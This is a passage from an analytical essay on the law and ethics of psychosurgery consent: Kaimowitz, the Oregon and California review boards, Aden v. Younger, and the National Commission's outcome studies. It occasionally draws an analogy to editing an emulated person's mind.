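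The Kaimowitz court then applied the three requirements of competence, knowledge and voluntariness for consent. It took them from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that American judges set out after trying Nazi doctors.

On competence, the judges accepted that a detained patient might be intelligent enough to understand his situation. Rodin had required an IQ of at least 80. But they held that confinement itself reduced a patient's capacity to make this decision, because staff made most decisions for him and life in the institution wore down his sense of his own worth. Gold finds this muddled, because there was no evidence that Doe could not understand the experiment, and confinement weakens a person's freedom to choose rather than his ability to understand. Gold is right about Doe, although people who have made hardly any decisions in 17 years may well be out of practice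 at weighing them.

The judges found the facts about the operation so uncertain that knowing consent was "literally impossible". Gold points out that this reasoning is too broad. If too little was known for Doe to consent, nobody else could have consented either, and all early experiments on people would be unlawful. Doe's lawyers had offered a narrower argument that better supports the result. They argued that this operation was at the limit of what the law allowed in experiments, and that a detained patient's consent was at the limit of what it accepted as free choice. Either doubt might be tolerable by itself, but not both together.

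Voluntariness was the strongest ground. Doe had lived under the hospital's complete control for 17 years, and he testified about how much it mattered to be allowed a lamp in his room or a picnic with his family. The hospital decided whether he got either, and its opinion would affect whether he ever left. The Harvard Crimson's *The Brain on Trial* reports that Yudashkin, the head of the state system, first asked him about surgery in May 1972. Doe told the court how extraordinary it was for a doctor to ask what he wanted. Yudashkin testified that detained patients tend to tell doctors what they think the doctors want to hear. The judges found the setting coercive even if everyone in it behaved well. The same reasoning would apply to an emulated person whose operator controlled everything she had.

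Gold cites a survey in which 66% of prisoners were willing to volunteer for malaria research, compared with 7.5% of firefighters and police officers and none of the professionals. Prisoners differ from police officers in other ways, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the effect of confinement.

The court also refused to let parents or guardians consent, explaining briefly that a guardian could not do what the patient could not legally do. Taken literally, that would abolish guardianship, which exists so that someone can make decisions the patient cannot, and the court conceded that guardians could consent in "traditional circumstances". Gold gives two better reasons. A guardian knows no more than the patient about an untried operation. And if guardians could consent where competent detainees could not, researchers would have a reason to experiment on the most disabled patients,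 who could not object.

### Free speech and privacy of mind

The lack of valid consent was enough to decide the case, but the judges added two constitutional grounds. The first was the First Amendment, which protects the expression of ideas. The judges reasoned that this freedom would be worthless without the freedom to produce ideas. Experimental psychosurgery often blunted emotion, deadened memory and limited the ability to form new ideas, so the state needed a compelling reason to perform it on people in its custody, and it had not shown one.

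The Kaimowitz judges reasoned similarly about privacy. The US Supreme Court had already protected the use of contraceptives, the viewing of obscene material at home and a woman's decision to end a pregnancy. The judges thought that a person's mental processes deserved at least as much protection, and that an experimental intrusion into a detained patient's brain violated the right to privacy.

Hardly any earlier case supported either step. Gold notes that the privacy decisions struck down laws against private acts and did not concern physical intrusion into anyone's mind. He also doubts that the new right adds anything, since operating on a person without valid consent is already battery, the civil wrong of touching someone without permission. *The Devil's Advocate*, an unsigned column in a journal of psychiatry and law, makes the same complaint and invokes the rule that courts should avoid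 constitutional questions they do not need to answer. It also warns that the right to generate ideas has no obvious limit, since drugs, psychotherapy, schools, churches, marriage and advertising all change what people think.

Gold accepts part of the free speech argument and offers three ways to limit it. Psychosurgery changes a person at once and extensively, while education works gradually. Psychosurgery also enters the body, and a patient under anaesthetic cannot resist it, whereas a bored pupil or a sceptical television viewer can resist what they hear. These distinctions separate surgery from advertising well enough, but they work less well for a drug that staff inject by force, since it also enters the body and the patient cannot resist it.

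Another difficulty is that the effect on the patient's ideas depends on the result of the operation. Gold describes a violent man with abnormal brain activity who became peaceful on medication, learned to read and write, and held a steady job for the first time. If surgery could do as much, it would increase the patient's freedom to think and speak. Settling the matter under the First Amendment therefore requires medical facts and a judgment about whether the changed person is better off.

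It is also unclear why a patient may not give up a right that belongs to him. The judges wrote that the Constitution prevented detained patients from consenting. Gold thinks they must have meant only that surgery without valid consent breaches these rights, because otherwise free patients could not consent either. On that reading, the constitutional grounds depend on the earlier finding about consent. They also depend on the state having detained the patients, so they would not apply to a private company that edited Ana's attachments.

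The court never said what reason would be compelling enough to justify psychosurgery without consent. Gold suggested three conditions: a well-founded prediction that the patient would otherwise be very dangerous, an operation that would remove the danger and nothing else, and no reasonable alternative, such as keeping the patient in hospital. He doubted that a state could often meet all three, since doctors could rarely predict danger accurately enough.

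### One rule for every detained patient

Under the court's rule, a detained patient cannot consent to experimental psychosurgery, however well he understands it and however calmly he chooses it. The rule works like what lawyers call an irrebuttable presumption, which no evidence can overturn. The defence wanted courts to judge each case by what the doctor had said and done, to which patient, in what circumstances and for what purpose. It argued that no hospital patient gives ideal consent, because sick people tend to agree to whatever a competent doctor proposes. The judges used this argument against the defence, reasoning that if free patients found it so hard to consent, a man in Doe's position had even less chance of doing so.

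That answer is clever but incomplete, because it does not show that every detained patient is equally unfree. The court gave a better one near the end of its reasoning, when it said that nobody could check the three elements reliably enough to justify such an invasive procedure. Doe's own case supports this claim about the people doing the checking. Slovenko had brought Doe to his university seminar in late 1972. Some of those present thought Doe wanted his release, others that he wanted to atone for the nurse's death, and others that he trusted the only people who had shown any interest in him. They disagreed even after meeting him, yet the committee approved his consent.

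If the court wrongly barred this operation, the patient lost access to an untested procedure with uncertain benefits, but if it wrongly allowed the operation, he permanently lost brain tissue. A flat rule is easier to defend when one mistake does so much more harm than the other, and harder to defend once a treatment has been shown to work.

The court may have drawn its line in the wrong place. Gold observes that voluntary patients may also feel unfree, since hospitals could often apply to detain those who asked to leave. In eighteen states, anyone could apply. The rule protected people with Doe's legal status but not others under much the same pressure.

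The objection about access to treatment is more serious. Gold argues that a ban on experimental surgery could block treatments that detained patients need more than anyone else, because people with repeated attacks of severe violence usually end up in institutions. Courts had recently begun to recognise that patients detained for treatment had a right to receive it. Gold would have let researchers offer a procedure once the evidence made it reasonable by the standards of others doing similar work. Some inmates also resented such protection. When Pennsylvania stopped medical experiments in its prisons, 96 of the 175 inmates at one prison protested that the research did them no harm and helped them pay fines and court costs.

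The protest shows that a ban can deprive prisoners of something they value, but it also shows why they volunteered. Witnesses at the trial said that enough people who were not in detention might volunteer for experimental psychosurgery, in which case researchers could develop it without men like Doe. Gold concluded that the Lafayette experiment failed even his more lenient test, because the evidence for it was wholly inadequate. Mark, the best-known advocate of surgery for violence, also thought surgeons should not operate on prisoners with epilepsy, because truly informed consent was so hard to get from them.

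### What the court left open

The judges tied their ruling to the medical knowledge of 1973. They wrote that if this kind of surgery became an accepted procedure, detained patients might be able to consent to it, with suitable review. They also held that detained patients could already consent to accepted neurosurgery. They did not explain how a procedure becomes accepted, and Gold points out that doctors often disagree about this. *The Devil's Advocate* criticizes the ruling for making the legal result depend on labels such as "accepted" and "experimental", and calls this a "labelectomy". Because the judges had answered no to the first question, they did not decide whether the state could permit the surgery if a patient validly agreed, though they expected serious constitutional problems. They also did not decide whether the surgery would be cruel and unusual punishment.

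The decision had little legal reach. It came from a circuit court, a trial court whose rulings do not bind other courts. It was also a declaratory judgment, a statement of the parties' legal rights, issued after the state had cancelled the experiment and Doe had been freed. Doe's court-appointed lawyers opposed the surgery he had at first wanted. Slovenko thought the three weeks of testimony sounded like a seminar because the issues were no longer concrete, and he noted that the opinion copied passages word for word from the briefs against the operation.

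Publicity had stopped the surgery four months before the judgment, and it continued to discourage similar work. Huebner and Kupers report that in February 1974 the Justice Department's crime agency announced it would no longer fund psychosurgery. Two months later the Los Angeles psychiatrist Louis Jolyon West, whose proposed centre for research on violence had also caused an uproar, said that nobody in his group "would go within ten miles of any prison to do a study now".

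The court's reasoning nevertheless had influence outside Michigan. In *Aden v. Younger*, a California appeal court called the decision "instructive and persuasive". The National Commission, however, in its 1977 report published by the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, would have allowed psychosurgery on prisoners and patients in mental institutions, with added safeguards.

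## The first review boards in Oregon and California, 1973 to 1976

The Michigan judges in Kaimowitz ruled out experimental psychosurgery for a whole class of patients. Oregon and California let surgeons continue if people outside the treating team approved each operation first. Oregon passed its law in 1973, shortly before the Michigan ruling, and California passed two in 1974.

### Oregon's nine-member board

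In Oregon, a Psychosurgery Review Board had to approve each patient's operation before anyone could perform it. The governor appointed the board's nine members from specified medical, psychological, neuroscientific and lay backgrounds. The National Commission described this approval process in its 1977 report, published by the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare.

The doctor first had to file a petition stating that the patient or a legal guardian had consented, that the operation had "legitimate clinical value" and that the patient needed it. The board then notified everyone concerned and held a hearing on consent. Its members had to find that the patient or guardian had agreed voluntarily, with adequate information, and still agreed. If they believed that a patient without a guardian lacked capacity, they had to ask for one to be appointed. Patient and guardian each had a right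 to a lawyer, and could ask for one to be appointed if they could not afford to pay. In Detroit, by contrast, Rodin had set up the committees that approved his own experiment.

Only after accepting the consent did the board consider whether the operation had clinical merit and suited this patient. It could approve the surgery only on four conditions:

- Doctors had already attempted all conventional therapies.
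- The patient met the criteria for selection.
- The operation offered hope of saving life, restoring health or relieving suffering.
- All other viable treatments had failed to produce satisfactory results.

Almost any operation offers some hope of relieving suffering, so the main obstacle was the requirement that all other treatments had failed. Board members could check the surgeon's claims by visiting the hospital, consulting outside experts and carrying out their own diagnostic evaluation. If the surgery went ahead, the board had to receive a written report of the outcome.

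### One approval in eight years

The board had received six requests since 1973 and approved one, for an operation that failed, according to a March 1981 newspaper report cited in *The Prefrontal Lobotomy in Oregon* (Baumann, 2014). By comparison, surgeons performed about 130 lobotomies on patients of Oregon State Hospital alone between 1947 and 1954.

Antipsychotic drugs explain much of that fall, but probably not all of it. A survey of neurosurgeons cited by the National Commission implies about 414 psychosurgical operations a year in the United States in the early 1970s. Oregon had roughly one per cent of the country's population, so at the national rate its surgeons would have performed about four a year, or more than thirty over the board's lifetime. The comparison is rough because four surgeons performed nearly half of the operations reported for 1973, and a state without one of them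 might have had few cases anyway. Still, the board received six petitions in eight years, which suggests that the review procedure discouraged most doctors from applying.

The single failure is weak evidence about the surgery, because an operation that helps three patients in four would still fail on the first patient a quarter of the time. The figures also don't show whether the board was right about the five operations it did not approve.

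In 1981 the legislature banned lobotomy as a psychiatric treatment. Baumann gives no reason for the change. Legislators may have seen little point in keeping a nine-member board for less than one petition a year, especially when the only approved operation had failed, but this is a guess based on the caseload. Constitutional law did not require the change, since the National Commission had concluded in 1977 that the Oregon model should survive a legal challenge. The history note to *Oregon § 426.740* in the Oregon Revised Statutes shows that a 1981 act repealed that part of the 1973 law.

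Oregon now lists psychosurgery among the grounds for disciplining a doctor. The medical board "may" refuse, suspend or revoke a licence on those grounds, according to the text reproduced in the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Amendments to Senate Bill 880* (2007), so a surgeon who operates risks losing the licence but does not lose it automatically. The Oregon Revised Statutes' *Rights of committed persons* separately bars psychosurgery on committed patients, even if they want it. They may still have convulsive therapy if they consent, and the director of the facility can override a refusal of that therapy for good cause, with the approval of an independent doctor.

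The threat to a surgeon's licence is a strong deterrent, but discipline comes after the operation, when the tissue has already been destroyed. The board had been able to stop a bad operation beforehand and, at least in principle, to approve a good one. The ban also ended the outcome reports, which would have shown whether newer operations should be reconsidered.

Oregon's ban does not cover deep brain stimulation (DBS) because DBS falls outside the state's definition of psychosurgery. The State of Oregon's *Deep Brain Stimulation & Functional Neurosurgery* (2013), a statement by the medical board, calls DBS accepted and promising and confirms that qualified doctors may perform it if they meet the standard of care. Oregon has gone from reviewing every case of psychosurgery to prohibiting lesion operations and leaving DBS to ordinary medical standards.

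### California's three doctors

California passed one law for people confined under its penal code and another for everybody else. Under the second law, the doctor had to explain the operation orally to the patient and to a responsible relative, guardian or conservator. The patient then had to sign a dated and witnessed consent, and could withdraw it at any time.

Three appointed doctors, two of them certified psychiatrists or neurosurgeons, examined the patient. All three had to agree that he had the capacity to consent, that other appropriate treatments had failed and that he "critically needed" the surgery. At least 72 hours had to pass between written consent and the operation. Doctors who broke these rules faced a $10,000 civil penalty or the loss of their licence.

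A three-day wait gives a patient time to reconsider after a persuasive conversation, but it would not have helped John Doe in Michigan, who still wanted the operation eleven weeks after signing his consent form.

Because a guardian might act out of self-interest, Oregon required a hearing with lawyers, followed by a separate decision on the operation. California did not allow proxy consent at all, and it also barred psychosurgery on anyone under 18.

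The two states also differed on who should judge. California's committees had no lay members. Under the 1976 version of the law, the hospital where the surgery would take place appointed one of the three doctors, and the local mental health director appointed the other two. The National Commission noted that medical confidentiality rules clearly covered an all-doctor committee. But doctors in the same field may share the treating surgeon's assumptions.

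Requiring a unanimous vote partly makes up for this. Suppose each reviewer would approve 90% of suitable operations and 30% of unsuitable ones. If the three judged independently, they would unanimously approve only about 3% of the unsuitable operations (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), but they would block about 27% of the suitable ones. That trade-off is reasonable if a needless lesion is much worse than a missed treatment. But if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, requiring unanimity offers much less protection.

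California required a court order for psychosurgery on prisoners. The warden or superintendent had to petition for it and name the illness or abnormality that justified the surgery. The court appointed an independent medical expert, and a public defender if the prisoner could not afford a lawyer. The judge first decided whether the prisoner had the capacity to consent and had exercised it in consenting. The judge then had to find that the operation would be beneficial, that there was a compelling interest in performing it, that there was no less onerous alternative and that it followed sound medical practice.

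California's legislature passed this law after Kaimowitz and did not accept that confinement alone destroys a person's capacity to consent. A judge with an independent expert can test whether a prisoner understands an operation, but it is much harder to test whether he would agree to it if he were free. Under the California law, the official who ran his prison filed the petition.

### The patient who wanted the operation

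In *Aden v. Younger*, two women, their doctors and another physician challenged California's law for people outside the criminal system. One woman had received electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), in which doctors pass an electric current through the brain to cause a seizure, and might need more. The law put ECT under nearly the same controls as psychosurgery. The other, whom the court called Betty Roe, wanted an operation on several targets in the brain. A California appeal court decided the case in April 1976.

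The patients in *Aden* argued for access to treatment on the basis of freedom of thought, which had been an argument against surgery in *Kaimowitz*. The judges accepted that California was not trying to control what patients thought. But the law would stop some patients from getting a treatment they needed and wanted, and others might not apply because officials could learn of their illness. Either way, the illness would continue to restrict their thinking. California therefore had to show that its rules served a compelling interest by the least drastic means.

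This argument is strongest when the treatment works. A severely depressed woman who recovers may be able to think about many things her illness had crowded out, but if the operation leaves her apathetic, preventing it would have protected her freedom of thought. Even though the state usually cannot know in advance which will happen, it should have to justify overruling her decision about her own mind.

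The judges readily accepted a committee that checked consent, because mental illness sometimes impairs the ability to understand a procedure and people in hospital face pressure to accept one. They extended this concern to voluntary patients, since "voluntary" often meant only that the person had not formally objected to being in hospital. They also upheld the duty to explain all known risks, even to a patient who would rather not hear them.

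For patients detained against their will, the judges went further and let the committee decide on treatment. They thought nobody could adequately confirm that a detained patient's consent was voluntary, so the state had to either prohibit the operation or let someone else decide. This kept treatment available where Kaimowitz would have barred it. But when three doctors agree that an operation is wise, they replace the patient's consent with their own judgment rather than making that consent free. The judges called this arrangement a "substitute decision-making process".

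The judges struck down the duty to inform a relative. It disclosed the patient's illness to someone who had no legal power to defend the patient's rights, so they doubted that it protected anyone.

### Why surgery and ECT got different rules

The question was harder when the patient was competent and voluntary and the committee had already confirmed her consent. The judges asked what could justify letting three doctors overrule both her and her physician. They struck down review of the merits of ECT for these patients because it was an established treatment with less serious hazards. They upheld the review for psychosurgery because the operation was experimental, hazardous and irreversible. They added that the treating doctor might not be objective and that damages could not make up for a permanent brain injury.

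The court's distinction between surgery and ECT had a weak factual basis. The state had wanted the court to take evidence on practical matters, such as whether there were enough psychiatrists to staff the committees. The judges declined because the case was about how patients could consent, not whether the treatments worked. Yet they based the different rules largely on how well each treatment worked and how much harm it did.

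Neither side seriously disputed that psychosurgery was experimental, and the American Psychiatric Association also considered it experimental, but the surgeon Orlando Andy considered it accepted therapy for some disorders. The *Aden* court relied on *Kaimowitz* for psychosurgery's effects on emotion and memory. The operation proposed in *Kaimowitz* was an amygdalotomy to control aggression, and the judges did not consider whether the operation Roe wanted had the same effects. They also acknowledged that ECT caused memory loss of unknown extent, that it might cause permanent brain damage, and that nobody knew how it worked.

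Some patients would have ranked psychosurgery as less intrusive than electroconvulsive therapy (ECT). In a study partly funded by the National Commission, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined people who had undergone cingulotomy. All the patients whose main complaint had been pain or depression greatly preferred the surgery to ECT. They were not neutral, since they had already chosen surgery and most had improved. But cingulotomy destroys only a small area, and it may well seem less intrusive to someone who dreads repeated seizures and memory loss. Calling all psychosurgery more intrusive than ECT ignores differences between operations and between patients.

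The court's general principle is sounder than its classification of the two treatments. Careful explanation cannot make up for doctors knowing little about a procedure, as the Kaimowitz judges also saw. Critics such as Breggin complained that the published results came mostly from surgeons who lacked the training or objectivity to assess them. Outside reviewers can at least recognise poor evidence and check whether doctors have really tried the alternatives. The point about damages is also persuasive, since winning a lawsuit would not restore what the patient had lost.

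Medical expertise does not make reviewers good judges of how much risk a person should accept. Three doctors may know better than the patient whether another drug is worth trying, but not how bad her remaining days are or whether she would give up some of her liveliness to be rid of constant dread. The requirement that treatment be "critically needed" left those judgments to the reviewers, and the court found the phrase unconstitutionally vague. The judges could see that it covered a suicidal patient whose life depended on treatment, but could not tell whether it also covered someone in no danger who could not keep a job or a marriage.

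The judges struck down the consent and review sections for both treatments entirely because the vague standard, the duty to inform relatives and the lack of adequate notice of hearings left too much to repair. They kept the patient's right to refuse psychosurgery. Later in 1976 the legislature passed a similar law, to take effect in 1977, which required the three doctors to find surgery "definitely indicated" and the least drastic alternative available at the time. The new wording directs doctors more towards comparing treatments, which they are qualified to do, although "definitely indicated" still gives them wide discretion to substitute their own view of an acceptable risk.

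The judges relied on psychosurgery being both unproven and irreversible. Good trials can show that an operation works, but they cannot make a lesion reversible. The National Commission thought that *Aden* left room for lighter regulation once surgeons had proved their techniques. The judges did not decide whether irreversibility alone would still justify letting a committee overrule a competent patient. If an engineer could undo an edit to Ana's attachments from a saved copy, the argument from irreversibility would be weaker, but only if someone other than the edited Ana could request the restoration. She might no longer want it herself.

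## The National Commission's evidence on outcomes, 1974 to 1977

The review boards in Oregon and California had to judge whether an operation suited a patient, although hardly anyone had measured the effects of psychosurgery well. In 1974 Congress ordered a national study, for which two research teams examined 61 patients. The teams found better results than the Kaimowitz judges had heard about in 1973.

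### A study in place of a moratorium

In September 1973 Senator Beall proposed a two-year halt to psychosurgery in every facility that received federal money. During the halt, a new commission would review how surgeons had been using the operations and examine enough cases for "an objective scientific evaluation". Senators dropped the moratorium during the floor debate, arguing that Congress had too little information to justify it. Congress also had too little information to know that the operations were safe, so this reasoning favoured the surgeons.

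House and Senate negotiators then trimmed the proposal further. The final law, U.S. Congress's *National Research Act* (1974), required the National Commission to study psychosurgery in the United States and recommend the circumstances, "if any", in which it might be appropriate. Exactly five of the Commission's eleven members had to have done research on human subjects, so researchers could not outvote the rest. The members included doctors, lawyers, psychologists, ethicists and the president of the National Council of Negro Women, but no neurosurgeon or psychiatrist.

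In June 1975 a group of scientific consultants advised the Commission to fund a survey of current practice and an independent examination of patients. They knew the examination would have gaps, because the examiners would meet most patients for the first time years after surgery and would have to rely on the treating doctors' records for what the patients had been like before.

### Which operations counted

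Congress's definition covered surgery on normal brain tissue if its purpose was to change or control behaviour or emotions. For diseased tissue, this had to be the sole purpose. The Commission changed "sole" to "primary", so its definition also covered operations meant chiefly to calm a patient, even if the surgeon also hoped to reduce seizures. Besides electrodes, the Commission included ultrasound, lasers and substances applied directly to the brain. It excluded ECT, as Congress had, and also tumour removal and surgery for epilepsy or Parkinson's disease.

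Congress had not said whether operations for pain counted as psychosurgery, and doctors disagreed. On its consultants' advice, the Commission excluded operations that cut the pathways carrying pain signals, but included those that left the sensation intact and made the patient mind it less. This distinction was sensible because someone who still feels pain but no longer suffers from it has had an emotion changed, and surgeons used cingulotomy for such patients as well as for depressed ones. But the inclusion of pain patients became the critics' main complaint, because those patients did better than most.

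Congress had asked about the five years up to the end of 1972, but the Commission studied 1965 to 1975 to find more patients and follow them for longer.

### Who was having psychosurgery

Elliot Valenstein, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, carried out the survey and found about 700 English-language articles published since 1970. Of these, 152 reported results from people who had seen the patients or their records. He also used a questionnaire that the psychiatrist John Donnelly had sent to 1,901 neurosurgeons. According to the Commission's 1977 report, published by the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the replies showed an average of 324 operations a year from 1971 to 1973, and the estimate rose to 414 after allowing for surgeons who had not replied.

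Donnelly himself told the Commission that there had been about 500 a year. Pain operations seem to explain the difference. The published account of the survey, *The incidence of psychosurgery in the United States, 1971–1973*, lists 1,039 operations for psychiatric conditions over the three years and 476 for intractable pain, a total of about 505 a year. The Commission apparently left pain patients out when it estimated how common psychosurgery was, although it included them when it measured outcomes.

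By the lower estimate, surgeons in Britain performed psychosurgery at twice the American rate, and surgeons in Australia at three times the American rate. Between 59 and 75 American neurosurgeons reported doing psychosurgery in any one year. Surgeons who did three or fewer operations a year performed about a quarter of the total, and Valenstein doubted that they could keep up their skills. At most 27% of the surgeons published their results.

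The published evidence was mostly weak. More than half of the articles reported no objective test results, and 16 of the 70 that mentioned tests referred only to an IQ test. Valenstein graded each article's methods from 1 (the best design) to 6 (a description with no comparison group). Almost 90% of the American articles got a 4 or worse, and 41% got a 6. The articles broadly agreed that patients with severe depression, anxiety or obsessions were the most likely to improve. They disagreed about schizophrenia and about whether surgery helped criminals or aggressive people who had no clear brain damage.

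Valenstein also checked the charge that surgeons were singling out women, minorities and prisoners. Women made up 56% of patients, about what one would expect from their diagnoses, though he did not examine whether psychiatrists made those diagnoses fairly. Among 600 patients of some of the country's most active psychosurgeons, one was Black, two were Asian American and six were Hispanic. If surgeons had operated on Black Americans in proportion to their share of the population, more than sixty of the 600 would have been Black. Valenstein found only seven operations on children since 1970. The only prisoners he found were the three Californians whose operations Breggin dated to 1968 and the Commission dated to 1972.

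These figures are good evidence that private surgeons were not operating mainly on minorities, but they are weaker evidence about public institutions, where critics most feared abuse. Most of the patients Valenstein could trace were middle-class people referred by private psychiatrists, and he found no reliable data on how many patients lived in institutions. The racial figures also came from the surgeons. M. Hunter Brown, a California surgeon, told the Commission that he and a colleague had reviewed 600 cases in 1974 and found one Black and six Hispanic patients, so this was probably the same count.

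The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Determination of the Secretary Regarding the Recommendation on Psychosurgery* (1978) noted that no one who commented on the Commission's report had submitted evidence against its findings on who the patients were.

### The minority conference

The Commission paid the National Urban Coalition to organise a conference on human experimentation, which more than 200 people attended in Reston, Virginia, in January 1976. Two Black neurosurgeons spoke about psychosurgery. Jesse Barber of Howard University thought it relieved some symptoms without serious side effects, and that the campaign against it had kept Black patients from an operation that might help them. Ernest Bates of the University of California at San Francisco agreed that minorities did not predominate among patients, but he warned surgeons against becoming tools of social or political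 institutions.

Barber's argument is a useful correction to the common reading of the racial figures. That only one patient in 600 was Black might mean that Black Americans had escaped abuse, or that they could not get specialist care. Brown blamed the low number on economics and public policy. The right reading depends on whether the operation worked, which the survey could not determine.

The conference as a whole was more wary than Barber. It wanted everyone to treat psychosurgery as experimental, with minority members on the review committees and reviewers who were "economically, professionally and emotionally independent" of those caring for the patient. A committee could stop an operation, but the patient could appeal to a national body. The conference opposed any psychosurgery on prisoners, people confined against their will, or sexual, political and social "deviants". It also wanted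 researchers to refuse money from police agencies and drug companies.

### The patients of four surgeons

Allan Mirsky and Maressa Orzack, neuropsychologists at Boston University, led the first of the two outcome studies. They asked surgeons with enough patients to write to those patients on the team's behalf. The team learned a patient's name only after the patient mailed back a consent form, and it needed separate permission to interview a relative or close friend.

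The team examined 27 adults two to nine years after surgery. Ten had prefrontal lesions made with ultrasound, eight had undergone orbital undercutting, which severs fibres beneath the frontal lobes, and two had undergone a form of leucotomy. The other seven had lesions in the cingulate region, and some of them also had lesions in or near the amygdala. Most of the 27 had suffered from depression or OCD. For comparison, the team tested eight patients who had not had surgery, matched for age, sex, and the type and length of illness.

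Fourteen of the 27 patients had very favourable results, were enthusiastic about the surgery and would have chosen it again in similar circumstances. Another seven had improved moderately, so 21 (78%) had improved in all. The remaining six were no better or had become worse. Marriages and jobs had not changed significantly across the group.

The surgical patients did about as well as the eight controls on most tests but worse at card sorting, in which the examiner changes the sorting rule without warning and the subject has to work out the new one. The surgical patients more often kept using the old rule, a typical sign of frontal lobe damage. On a test of sustained attention, patients with poor outcomes responded to the wrong signals more often than the controls, and patients with good outcomes less often. The attention results suggest that some of the scores reflected how ill a patient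 still was as well as the effects of the surgery.

The other team, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, consisted of the neuropsychologists Hans-Lukas Teuber and Suzanne Corkin and the neurologist Thomas Twitchell. Their study was already under way when the Commission paid to expand it. They examined 34 cingulotomy patients, all operated on by the same surgeon, and took no part in decisions about treatment. They saw 18 of the patients both before and after surgery, which makes theirs the stronger of the two designs. Four other men who had had the operation declined to take part.

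The results differed by diagnosis. Of 11 patients with persistent pain, nine had complete or nearly complete relief. Of seven whose main symptom was depression, five had full or partial relief. The other 16 had OCD or other psychiatric disorders. The Commission described their results only as "mixed", though these patients still spoke well of their surgeon. The number of patients with jobs rose from 15 to 18, entirely because more women were working.

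Teuber's team tested the patients between four and 18 months after surgery. The only loss they found was that patients were slower to learn a maze that they had to trace with a stylus by touch alone, though this generally improved with time. Those tested more than four months after surgery scored higher on IQ tests than they had before it, which may have been because they felt better or simply because they were taking the test for a second time.

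Teuber concluded that a modest loss from the surgery might be impossible to detect among the patients' many other handicaps. Patients who had previously received ECT did worse than those who had not on fluency, several kinds of memory, and recognising faces, and those who had received more than fifty treatments had severe memory problems. Teuber warned that ECT might not be the cause, because these patients' ages and long, severe illnesses could also explain the difference.

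### How many patients improved

The Commission wrote that "more than half of the patients improved significantly", which means at least 31 of the 61 patients. The table gives a strict count, which includes only very favourable results and complete or nearly complete relief, and a loose count, which also includes moderate and partial improvement.

| Group | Patients | Strict count | Loose count |
|---|---|---|---|
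| Mirsky and Orzack, all diagnoses | 27 | 14 | 21 |
| Teuber's team, pain | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Teuber's team, depression | 7 | full and partial relief not separated | 5 |
| Teuber's team, OCD and other disorders | 16 | no figure given | no figure given |
| Total | 61 | at least 23 (38%) | at least 35 (57%) |

The loose count supports the Commission's claim even if none of the 16 patients in the last group improved. Under the strict count, the claim requires eight more successes. If all five depressed patients who improved had full relief, three successes among the 16 would be enough. That is quite possible, so the claim is defensible, but "significantly" makes it sound more secure than it was.

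Later results for cingulotomy were in much the same range. Discover magazine describes a Harvard study in which a little over a third of patients had major improvement and another quarter possibly responded. Neither that study nor the Commission's two is enough to establish a precise success rate. Even if the 61 patients in the Commission's studies had been a random sample of psychosurgery patients, 31 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 38% and 63%.

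### Pain patients and repeat operations

George Annas, who directed Boston University's Center for Law and Health Sciences, attacked the evidence within months in *The Attempted Revival of Psychosurgery* (1977). He charged that the Commission had reached its favourable finding only by redefining psychosurgery to include operations for pain. He counted 15 pain patients, 11 of them successes, and calculated that the success rate fell from a majority to about 43% without them.

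His percentages imply 20 successes among the other 46 patients and 31 among all 61, the smallest possible majority. The Commission's summary listed 11 patients whose main problem was pain, with nine successes among them. Removing them from the same total leaves 22 successes among 50 patients, or 44%. Annas was therefore right, by either set of figures, that the majority depended on the pain patients.

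Annas's charge fails on the loose count. Without the pain patients, at least 26 of the remaining 50 had improved, or 52%, not counting the 16 with mixed results. The 50% threshold also has no special importance. If surgery really relieved 44% of people for whom every other treatment had failed, that would be a strong reason to keep it available. Annas's calculation shows that the Commission should have reported pain separately, but not that the other operations were useless.

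Annas also made a calculation that bears more directly on whether the operations worked. Twenty of the 61 patients had undergone psychosurgery more than once, five of them three times. He argued that each earlier operation could reasonably count as a failure, which would lower the success rate among patients not treated for pain to below 30%. He appears to have divided 20 successes by 71 operations, which gives 28%. This assumes that none of the repeat operations were on pain patients, although the Commission's count of 20 repeat patients covers everyone in both studies. If repeats were equally common among pain patients and the others, the rate would be about 31%, so the error matters little.

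Whether to count patients or operations depends on the question. A patient deciding whether to begin treatment wants to know the chance of eventually feeling better, and may accept a second operation. A reviewer asking whether one lesion works should count the first operation as a failure if it did not help. Repeat operations remained common in later practice. NEJM Clinician summarises a study of cingulotomy for depression in which 16 of 33 patients responded poorly and had further surgery a year later. Each repeat operation destroys more tissue, so an approval for "a cingulotomy" may understate what the patient is likely to undergo.

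Annas then compared his figure of under 30% with the success rate that the anaesthetist Henry Beecher had reported for placebo surgery. He suggested that psychosurgery might work less well than a placebo for anything except pain. The comparison is weak because Beecher's best-known evidence came from operations for angina, a form of chest pain. Also, people with years of unrelieved depression or OCD had already had many chances to respond to a hopeful doctor and a new treatment. But Annas was right that the Commission could not rule out a placebo effect.

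### What the two studies could miss

Neither team compared surgery with a sham operation, in which the surgeon performs the procedure without making a lesion. Mirsky and Orzack used their eight controls to compare test scores, so they could not estimate how many similar patients would have recovered without surgery. Some of the patients examined up to nine years later would probably have improved anyway, because depression can lift by itself and people tend to agree to drastic treatment when they are at their worst.

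The Commission acknowledged part of this problem, observing that the surgeons were unusually attentive, that their patients were devoted to them, and that a less interested surgeon might get worse results. If so, some of the benefit came from the relationship, which a doctor could offer without destroying brain tissue.

The choice of patients probably also made the results look better. Annas argued that surgeons worried about malpractice suits would not volunteer their worst cases. Patients who felt damaged or angry may also have been less willing to answer a letter from the surgeon who had operated on them. This second concern applies mainly to Mirsky and Orzack's study, since only four of the 38 patients Teuber's team approached refused. All 61 patients were white, and none were children. The studies included no amygdalotomies for violence, so they could not show whether John Doe's proposed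 operation in Michigan would have been safer than the judges feared.

On safety, the Commission wrote that none of the 61 patients had suffered significant neurological or psychological impairment attributable to the surgery. But its summary reported that three patients with no history of brain injury or convulsions had seizures afterwards, and one of them needed continuing medication. The Commission had also reported the card-sorting errors. Comparing 27 patients with only eight controls could also miss a loss large enough to change someone's life. By the usual statistical standard, a comparison of that size will reliably detect a difference in average IQ only if it is about 17 points or more.

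The tests covered intelligence, attention, memory, fluency and movement. They did not measure warmth, initiative or conscience, which doctors had long suspected lobotomy of dulling. Interviews with relatives could have revealed such changes, but they required the patient's permission, and the Commission did not report their results separately in its summary.

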